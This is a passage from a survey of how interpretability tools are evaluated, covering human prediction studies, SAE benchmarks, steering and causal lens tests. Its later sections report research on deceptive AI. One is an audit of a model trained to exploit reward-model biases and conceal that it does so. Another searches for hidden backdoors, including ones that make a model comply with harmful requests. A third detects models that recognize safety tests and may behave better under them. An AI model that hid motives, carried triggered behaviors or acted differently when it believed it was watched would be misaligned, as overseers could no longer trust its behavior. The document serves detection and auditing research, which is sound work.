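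*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared judgments by people and by language models on explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for their own answers. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gave the opposite one. On yes-or-no questions, annotators' inferences from the explanations matched the model's answers about 80% of the time.

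Other annotators rated the explanations for factual correctness and coherence. Across explanations for the same question, these ratings correlated at 0.012 with how accurately people could predict the model. Different raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388, so Chen and colleagues conclude that noisy ratings can't account for the result. The explanations were a model's statements about itself rather than readings of its activations, but judging a plausible text poses the same problem in both cases.

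People are also poor judges of whether they have understood. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 participants predict how a simulated AI would classify abstract time series, a task in which general knowledge was no help. Highlighting marked the part of each series that supposedly determined the AI's answer. The researchers varied how much of the highlighting overlapped with the part that actually determined it.

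| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so more than a third of participants in the last two groups felt they understood an AI that their group could hardly predict. Across all conditions, no self-rating correlated with prediction accuracy above 0.24. The experiment also shows that a better fidelity score does not necessarily help a reader. Raising the overlap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

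Readers can predict answers accurately without being able to state the rule. When the highlighting was fully correct, 23 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, but nine of them described the wrong pattern and two reported no pattern. Prediction therefore measures whether an output helps someone answer a particular question, which is narrower than full understanding.

### Predicting what activates a unit

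Image researchers ran some of the first careful prediction experiments on units inside networks. A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimized to activate one unit as strongly as possible. Its advocates hoped it would isolate what makes a unit respond, such as a dog's eye, which in ordinary photographs nearly always appears with the rest of the face.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) tested this hope on an image-recognition network. Each participant saw nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a new photograph, each with a square covering a different area. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

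Participants chose correctly 68% of the time with synthetic images and 66–67% with simpler references, such as photographs that strongly activated the unit. With no reference images, they were still correct 60% of the time. Chance was 50%, so most of their success above chance came from the question itself. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was correct 63% of the time. The references helped, but synthetic images had no clear advantage over photographs.

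Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the analysis excluded anyone who failed hidden attention checks, and two of the researchers who designed the task did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd. The covering square may have made some units hard to test, because its size was fixed and it could hide more or less than the relevant detail.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used a similar method to compare individual neurons with directions from a learned dictionary. They collected 16,835 responses from 481 participants. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction beside nine contrasting images, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. They were right 83.5% of the time for dictionary directions, compared with 78.8% for neurons.

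However, the contrasting images often showed different kinds of objects. If a neuron responds to fish scales, its strongest images show fish and its weakest might show dogs. A participant could then choose the fish without noticing the scales. To reduce this semantic confound, the researchers picked weakly activating images from the same or related categories and repeated the experiment. The advantage of dictionary directions did not disappear:

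| Network | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, after the control | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, after the control | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and judged that the control had only partly removed the confound. Their dictionaries also came from a method other than SAEs, and each covered only the images that most activated one neuron. The study is good evidence that people can more easily recognize what the strongest images for a dictionary direction have in common, but it doesn't test whether people can predict weaker activations.

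The result still shows something that reconstruction error would not capture. A complete list of neuron values reproduces a layer's activation exactly and a dictionary only approximates it, so without a limit on the number of active components, MSE would always rank the neurons first.

### Why the strongest activations mislead

In many studies, raters see the inputs that most activate a unit and judge whether a description fits them. Suppose a latent is active on text about any planet but most strongly on text about Mars. The descriptions "Mars", "planets" and "astronomy" all fit its ten strongest examples. Texts about Jupiter, which activate the latent more weakly, would rule out "Mars", and texts about stars, which don't activate it, would rule out "astronomy". Raters who see only the top ten examples have no reason to prefer "planets", the correct description.

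Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead measure the correlation between a unit's activation and the described concept across all inputs:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation on input $i$, $c_i$ indicates whether the concept is present, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are their standard deviations. The activations take little compute to obtain, but people have to supply the concept labels. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", paid raters mislabeled about 13% of images.

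This error rate does great damage when a concept is rare. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate would mark about 9 of them and about 129 of the others, so 94% of the marks would be wrong. Even when two independent raters both report a lizard, the probability that they are right is only

$$\frac{0.01\times0.87^2}{0.01\times0.87^2+0.99\times0.13^2}\approx 0.31$$

The researchers used this kind of calculation to combine ratings. They replaced the 1% starting probability with an estimate from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text. If SigLIP estimates a 50% chance that an image contains a lizard, two positive ratings raise the probability to 98%. They also used SigLIP to select the most informative images for people to label, then reweighted the results to correct for the selection.

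These changes lowered the estimated cost of a study of 1,000 descriptions from $108,000 to $720. The later version, *Beyond Top Activations*, reports a smaller reduction, about 40-fold. It attributes a factor of 13 to choosing better images and a factor of 3 to combining ratings better.

In the earlier version's comparison of five description methods, the best method picked a single concept from a fixed list and had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods that used language models to write free-form descriptions averaged about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these two methods focused on the strongest activations and so produced descriptions that were too specific. The best method used SigLIP, which was also used to combine the ratings. This might have favored it, but it also came first when the ratings were combined without SigLIP.

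### Automated interpretability scoring

An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to label. Researchers therefore use language models both to write the descriptions and to test them. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on a large collection of text and record where a latent is active.
2. Show a language model some of the active passages and ask it for a short description.
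3. Give a second language model the description and new passages, and ask it to predict the latent's activity.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The prediction in the third step takes several forms. In simulation, the second model estimates the latent's strength at each token. In detection, it predicts only whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent. All three are prediction experiments with a language model as the reader, so a false description lowers the score even if the reconstruction is perfect.

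The score also depends on which model writes the description. If a latent is active on planets but the first model calls it "astronomy", the latent gets a low score because of that model's mistake. A new prompt or a better description-writing model can raise the score without changing the SAE.

The choice of inactive passages also matters. The descriptions "astronomy" and "planets" score equally well if the inactive passages are recipes and sports reports. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a harder test, in which people used a description to choose between a text that strongly activated a latent and a similar text that did not activate it. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages can still hide false positives, which become far more numerous when the latent is active only as often as it is in ordinary text. The experiment that spliced in values predicted from descriptions showed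 this.

The scores seem to reflect what people find clear, although partly random SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapts the procedure to image models by using captions. A user study supported the resulting scores. Other standard interpretability metrics for image SAEs did not correlate with these scores or with one another.

### Inputs that should activate a latent

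A latent can activate only on inputs that fit its description and still fail to activate on many of them. Automated tests rarely detect this because random inactive passages seldom contain the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure these failures directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collect 15 passages that activate a latent, ask a language model to write ten similar ones without giving it a description, and run the new passages through the SAE. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages that activate it.

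In an SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of those tested scored at least 0.9 for automated interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Poor imitations by the language model don't explain why generated passages failed to activate a latent. Human annotators, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of these failed passages as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

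When a latent has low sensitivity, its inactivity is weaker evidence that the concept is absent. Suppose the model represents Mars on half of a set of prompts, and a "Mars" latent is never active on the others. If the latent's sensitivity is 0.9, its inactivity lowers the probability that the model is representing Mars from 50% to 9%. If its sensitivity is 0.5, the probability only falls to 33%. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one is active in its place. A "planets" latent might miss Mars this way, because using one latent instead of two makes the code sparser.

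Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents but only 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, although wider SAEs usually reconstruct activations better. A reader checking whether a concept is absent may therefore learn more from a narrow SAE, even if its reconstruction error is higher. This comparison covers only fairly common latents that remained active on short passages, a filter that excluded 79% of latents in the widest SAEs. Among SAEs of the same width, a higher L0, which usually lowers reconstruction error, went with slightly better sensitivity, so the two goals don't always conflict.

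### Scoring without a description

Paulo and Belrose developed ways to score a latent without describing it. In intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the one that does not. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths, so the test covers weak activations too.

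The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model and averaged 65%, or 78% on the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. In a smaller check, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, so a language model could stand in for a person on this task almost as well as another person could. But the human scores came from people who knew the project, and outsiders might find the task harder.

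An alternative that needs less compute uses a small model to convert each passage into a vector and checks whether the vectors for the active passages lie close together. Its correlation with the human intruder scores was only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this method makes latents look less understandable than they are, partly because the vectors reflect each passage as a whole and give too little weight to the token that activates the latent.

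Description-free scores help locate a fault. If people can spot the intruder but a description predicts activations badly, the problem is probably in the description. But spotting the intruder shows only that a latent's active passages have something in common. It doesn't show that the latent responds to every passage of that kind, or that a user who reads only the label "planets" will learn anything true.

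### Persuasive errors and how to control for them

Specific details make an output useful, but they can also make a false output convincing. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues showed 950 participants visual explanations of image classifiers' predictions. For photographs of birds, participants believed 66–76% of the correct predictions and 54–67% of the wrong ones, depending on the explanation method. They still valued the explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. NLA explanations carry the same risk because, in some models, most of their checkable claims are false.

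In the human test in *SAEExplainer*, annotators did not know which method had produced a description, and the researchers randomized the order of questions and answers. Blinding keeps annotators from favoring a method they know or expect to win, but fluent false text can still mislead them because they can't see the activation.

Baselines help measure how much of a result comes from the output. Researchers can have people predict a model's behavior first without its explanation and then with it, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does. Researchers can also include deliberately bad outputs. When Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, prediction accuracy fell from 83% to 38%, so their test could detect a misleading explanation. For interpretability tools, outputs taken from a different input or a random SAE serve the same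 purpose. If a tool does no better than these baselines, the test has not shown that it informs its readers, even if they rate it highly.

The most direct protection is to ask people about claims that researchers can check. Kim and colleagues also showed people explanations for four possible answers at once, without the answers' names, and asked which answer was correct. With the best method, people chose correctly 71% of the time when the classifier had been right about the bird, but only 26% when it had been wrong, about the same as guessing. This difference had not appeared when the researchers asked whether a single explanation was convincing. For the planet prompt, researchers could similarly give readers several candidate planets, including plausible wrong ones, and ask which one the model had represented.

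## Tests with known answers and auditing tasks

To check whether readers picked the right planet, researchers need to know which planet the model represented, and nobody can look this up in an ordinary model. They therefore construct cases in which they know the answer beforehand, because they labeled the text, generated the activations themselves or trained a behavior into the model. Then they compare how often people, AI agents or simple classifiers find the answer with the tool and without it:

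$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{tool}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no tool})$$

If readers name Mars 80% of the time from the prompt alone and 83% of the time with a lens's output, the lens has raised that rate by only three percentage points.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues combined eight measures of SAE quality in SAEBench. Two are loss recovered and the automated interpretability score, and the other six use concepts that researchers have already labeled.

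| Test | What researchers do | What a good SAE allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier on the few latents that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it | Accurate classification from one or a few latents |
| Absorption | Look for words starting with S that the "starts with S" latent misses | Few misses |
| RAVEL | Copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan | The model still answers that Parisians speak French |
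| Unlearning | Force latents for biology to negative values | Worse answers about hazardous biology, but not about other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, then remove the gender latents | The classifier relies on profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove the latents for one profession | Only the classifier for that profession gets worse |

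Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstruction for their sparsity, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka SAEs. Yet in the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Gated SAEs also recovered more of the loss than P-annealing SAEs but did worse on absorption.

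Widening the SAEs produced a similar conflict. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and the automated interpretability score, but most designs got worse on absorption and SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wide SAEs split a concept into fragments, so that no small group of latents covers the whole concept. Matryoshka SAEs may fragment concepts less because their training on small subsets of latents favors general concepts.

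These results depend on the model. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared, perhaps because that model represents professions and demographic traits only weakly. The labeled concepts also cover a small fraction of any SAE's latents.

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other. In sparse probing, every SAE beat the 65% accuracy of a classifier that used the same number of raw coordinates from the residual stream. But simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, and Chanin cites work in which SAE-based classifiers did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. An SAE that ranks high on SAEBench therefore may not be the best available way to answer a question.

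### An audit of the benchmark

Chanin audited SAEBench's general quality measures, along with sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. One check was to score the same published SAE five times, changing only the random seed. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single-run scores must differ by about

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

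before a researcher can be 95% confident that the difference isn't noise.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

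For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs of five designs on synthetic activations with known features. Each measure's ranking of the SAEs was compared with their ranking by the true quality of their latents' directions, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87 for sparse probing, depending on the task and the number of latents, and −0.03 for TPP with the standard ten latents. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so with 500 latents SCR tended to rank the worse SAEs higher.

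Chanin then built a perfect SAE from the true features. With ten latents, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so tests with known answers can misrank tools just as fidelity losses can. Sparse probing had the milder fault of being too easy to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

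The remaining check tracked the measures as four SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. A useful measure should generally improve as an SAE learns. With 500 latents, SCR and TPP got worse, which would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of ten latents. None of the measures separated the SAEs as clearly and consistently as MSE did.

Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP, two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs came first. Their leads on RAVEL and absorption remain, although Chanin didn't audit absorption. Their lead on sparse probing is less secure, because SAEBench scores fell within a narrow range and the version with one latent is fairly noisy. The synthetic tests described earlier also favored Matryoshka SAEs. The case that reconstruction error underrates this design is still good, but it now rests on fewer tests.

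The audit gives less reason to trust any ranking of similar SAEs. The benchmark's measures agreed moderately across very different designs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 across four variants of the Matryoshka design. Chanin could not check RAVEL or the automated interpretability score against known features because both need real language. The training results come from one model.

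### Interpretability scores and steering

Some researchers want to use an SAE to change a model's behavior as well as to read its activations. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are also better for steering. To steer with latent $i$, they added its direction $d_i$ to the activation,

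$$h' = h + \alpha\,m_i\,d_i$$

where $m_i$ reflects how strongly the latent normally activates and $\alpha$ is an adjustable factor. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the whole score zero. A fluent paragraph about planets would fail if the user had asked for a cake recipe and got none.

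Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of L0, and compared the SAEs' interpretability scores with how well they steered the models. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation rose to 0.54 at an L0 of 50. At the two highest values of L0 it was slightly negative, but not distinguishable from zero.

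Many latents have little effect when a researcher strengthens them. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents that made the model's next-token predictions much more or much less concentrated. This improved the steering score by 52.5% on average over an existing method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between steering score and interpretability was about zero.

The interpretability score can still be useful for reading activations. It depends on what activates a latent, so it doesn't test how steering with the latent's direction changes the output. A latent could detect Mars reliably even if adding its direction never made the model write about Mars. A researcher who needs an SAE for steering should test steering directly.

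### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a task closer to a real investigation. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advice to see a doctor. It was then trained to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

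The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no prior information about this exercise. It questioned the target, formed hypotheses and submitted a report. Depending on the condition, it could also use an SAE, an NLA or a search tool for the target's training data. The researchers trained the SAE and the NLA at the same layer, just before the middle of the network, on generic text that didn't include the synthetic documents.

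To win, the agent had to establish the root cause in its report, which was that the target knew of its biases as documented errors of reward models. Noticing the chocolate was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a fixed rubric, which two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their own grades on 22 reports. They had also added a clause crediting evidence from the model's activations, because an earlier rubric undervalued it.

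| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Win rate of 12–15%, compared with under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| Data from all training stages | Higher win rate | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit | No reliable gain |

The win rates in the first row come from Anthropic's summary. In a typical winning run without training data, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the NLA's explanations of the response. Some explanations described the behavior as a known reward model bias, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward model bias in general.

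When the agent could search only the pretraining data, it often tried "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Search alone did well here, and the NLA was nearly a distraction. Agents that could search all the data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and spent most of their searches there. The NLA's value therefore depended partly on the auditor's search habits, and a more methodical auditor would have needed it less.

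A win rate of 12–15% also means that most audits failed. If each run succeeded independently 13% of the time, ten runs would include at least one success with probability $1-0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$. But an auditor who didn't know the answer would still have to recognize a correct report among the ten. The NLA helped by suggesting what the individual biases had in common, but it didn't significantly increase the number of them that agents found.

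FVE would have been a poor measure of this contribution because it averages over activations, and reward models are relevant to very few of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of the hidden motive in explanations for nine prompts during NLA training. Mentions generally increased, but with an unexplained spike around the midpoint. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

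The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target, so its weights already held knowledge of the Oxford study, even though the NLA's training text contained no documents about it. A trace of chocolate in the activation might have led the verbalizer to add reward model bias from that knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation encodes. Such an inference would still help an auditor find the root cause, but it wouldn't show that the target was representing the motive at that token. The SAE had no comparable knowledge, so the experiment doesn't compare how well the two tools read the same vector.

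### Searching for backdoors with lenses

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and tested whether different methods that compare the altered model with the original could reveal them. The hidden behaviors included a fixed reply, a topic inserted into normal answers, a negative view of one person and compliance with harmful requests.

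One method subtracted the original model's weights from the altered model's and found the directions that the extra training had strengthened most. A lens then turned each direction into a ranked list of words. The score was the rank of a target word in the list. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, a good list would have "whale" near the top.

Half of the 12 settings used extra training to hide the backdoor on ordinary text. Judged by the median layer, the Jacobian lens ranked the target word better than the logit lens did in ten of the 12. It rarely improved the combined ranking over all layers, because unrelated words recur from layer to layer. The J++-lens improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings and put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them.

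Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the learned weights in the J++-lens mostly discard groups of activations that produce poor word lists. This may account for some of the improvement. The labeled questions used to choose the weights don't concern backdoors, so the test is reasonably independent of the lens's training.

The lens results have two limits. On backdoors without the extra concealment training, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as any method that used a lens. The extra training suppressed the backdoors' effects on ordinary text, and the weight-based method was more useful for these concealed backdoors. However, other changes to the training could hide a backdoor from the weight-based method but not from comparisons of outputs or activations.

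Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections appeared in the controls too. For example, one method ranked the trigger near the top whether or not it activated any hidden behavior, so it had found what the model learned to recognize rather than a backdoor. Comparing only with the original model would not have revealed this error.

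The target-word score also requires researchers to know what they are looking for. An auditor who doesn't know that the backdoor concerns whales has to pick "whale" out of a list of unrelated words. The score ranks methods by how promising their lists are, but it doesn't measure how often an auditor would succeed.

### Detecting whether a model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers can look for signs of this recognition in its written reasoning, but the model may recognize the test without mentioning it. Researchers have no label for the model's internal judgment, so they cannot check a tool's reading of it against a known answer.

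Fraser-Taliente and colleagues approached this problem by changing conditions that should make the model more or less likely to recognize a test. They read NLA explanations at 50 random tokens in each response from Claude Opus 4.6 and flagged the response if any explanation indicated awareness of a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 evaluations, including seven on which the model never mentioned a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected.

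These changes show that the NLA's measurements move in the right direction, but they don't show whether the NLA is right about a particular response. On one evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail someone, using the NLA flagged fewer responses than reading the model's written reasoning did. The sample of 50 tokens from several thousand had often missed the relevant passage.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model that labels each of its responses. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model to keep using the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. When a system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared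 in fewer than 1% of responses on every dataset.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. They fitted every tool to the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. For the Jacobian lens, they summed the probabilities it gave to words related to testing, and in some versions subtracted the probabilities of words related to ordinary use. They scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance.

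| Prompts | Jacobian lens, published word list | Jacobian lens, best of 22 readouts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

With Anthropic's published word list, the lens was barely better than chance. The best alternative raised the median to 0.717 by changing only which words were counted, so the result reflects the user's method as much as the lens. The figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of 22 readouts on the same prompts that they report.

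The other tools were not reliable either. The best linear classifier had a median AUC of 0.661. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, reached 0.632. With the oracle's special training switched off, it scored 0.362 on the same question and 0.580 when it could use its best question format and layer. Most of the apparent gain from training on the original question therefore came from an unfavorable baseline.

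Some of the successes may reflect surface cues. On BBH, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A tool could do well there by detecting the question's format. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.657 for the best lens readout and to 0.519 for the published word list.

The label is also flawed, because it tracks resemblance to an exam more closely than suspicion of a safety test. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of MMLU exam questions but only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, although the original model more often suspected the intent behind the harmful requests. The best readings came from the position just before the model began to reason. Some recognition may develop later, so a low AUC could partly mean that the activation didn't yet contain the answer. Even so, Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy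 in several respects, because the model relied on conspicuous cues and marked its judgment with a symbol.

### Planted and natural behaviors

A planted behavior may be easier to find than a natural one. The audited version of Haiku was trained on documents that described its motive and tied dozens of habits to it. A natural fault may have no single cause and may not be described in any document. But training a model to conceal planted behaviors could make them harder to find, so success rates on these behaviors are uncertain estimates of success in practice.

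Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a natural fault whose cause they later confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Across five transcripts, that language appeared in NLA explanations well before the model wrote in it, while other foreign languages were almost never mentioned. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples.

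The confirmation makes this more convincing than a plausible explanation alone. But the case had no comparison group of investigators without an NLA, who might have reached the same hypothesis from the odd replies. It therefore shows that an NLA can contribute to a successful investigation, but not how much using one improves the chances of success.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, having used such tools on the company's own models, sees a growing need for them because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The team says that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on this work. However, the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

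## Causal tests

An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know in advance what a tool should report, but can still test the tool's output by experiment. If a lens shows "Mars" before the model answers "red", then removing Mars from the activation should make "red" less likely, and replacing it with Jupiter should make the model answer with Jupiter's color. Researchers can also change the model's state without using the tool, for example by rewriting the prompt, and check whether the tool's output changes to match.

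Šekrst and Geld argue that intervening on an activation gives direct evidence about whether a description of it is true, because the result can confirm or refute the role the description assigns to it. A verbalizer that switches the names of Mars and Jupiter can still allow perfect reconstruction. But someone who took its "Jupiter" literally would expect removing the Mars direction to change nothing, and the experiment would show a change.

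### Ablating and swapping Mars

A lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction at each layer. With $v_M$ for the "Mars" direction, ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{v_M^\top h}{\|v_M\|^2}\,v_M$$

The remaining layers then finish the computation, and the researcher compares the model's new prediction with the original one.

A lens-coordinate swap replaces Mars with another concept instead of just deleting it:

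1. Put the directions for Mars and Jupiter side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$.
2. Compute $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two entries of $c$ are the amounts of Mars and Jupiter in the activation.
3. Exchange the two entries to get $\sigma(c)$, and write the result back as $h' = h + V(\sigma(c)-c)$.
4. Do this at every token position across a band of layers, and let the model finish.

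The pseudoinverse corrects for overlap between the directions. Suppose both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the activation contains $3v_M + 0.5v_J$. Its dot product with $v_J$ is 2, mostly because the Mars direction overlaps with the Jupiter direction, but the pseudoinverse gives the correct amounts, 3 and 0.5. After the swap, the activation contains $0.5v_M + 3v_J$, and everything outside these two directions stays the same. If the model uses this content to look up a color, its answer should change from "red" to "orange".

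Swapping is the more demanding test because many kinds of damage could make "red" less likely, but few would put "orange" in its place. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

### Results for the lenses

On multihop prompts like these, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as ablating the logit or tuned lens's direction. Swaps along Jacobian lens directions also flipped the answer substantially more often at all three model scales. On 50 two-step questions, these swaps changed the model's top prediction to the answer implied by the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and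 Opus 4.5.

As a fidelity loss, KL divergence measures a lens's error, but in a causal test it measures the effect of an ablation. In the earlier example, the model gave "red" and "orange" 80% and 20%, and the lens gave them 50% each, for a divergence of 0.19 nats. Suppose that ablating the lens's direction for Mars moves the model's own prediction from 80% and 20% to 50% each. The divergence is again 0.19 nats, but both distributions now come from the model, so it measures how much the model's answer depended on Mars. A larger value therefore counts in favor of the lens, unless the ablation has damaged the model.

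The test somewhat favors the Jacobian lens, because the lens derives its directions from their average effect on later outputs. But the Mars direction is based on its effect on the word "Mars", while the ablation measures what happens to "red". The Mars direction might still contain a little of "red", so Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of intermediate concepts with direct swaps of answers at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

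A causally important concept can also account for little variance. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers derived a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split each direction into a combination of 25 Jacobian lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically explained 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it alone flipped 61% of answers, while swapping only the remainder flipped 28%. A reconstruction that kept only the remainder would have a much lower MSE than one that kept only the lens part, yet it would lose most of what determines the answer.

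The R-lens was tested with a similar ablation on 30 multihop questions. The intermediate concept's direction was removed at the second-to-last token, and a language model graded eight answers per question sampled before the ablation and eight sampled after. In nearly all models, ablating R-lens directions lowered accuracy much more than ablating Jacobian or logit lens directions. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers. Although the sample is small, the result supports the R-lens's readings of early layers, where the Jacobian lens shows mostly noise.

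A readout can be correct even if a swap has no effect. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in an obvious but unnamed language. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping Spanish for French changed the author it named from "García Márquez" to "Victor Hugo", but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A failed swap shows only that the model didn't rely on that direction for that output, so the concept may still have been present.

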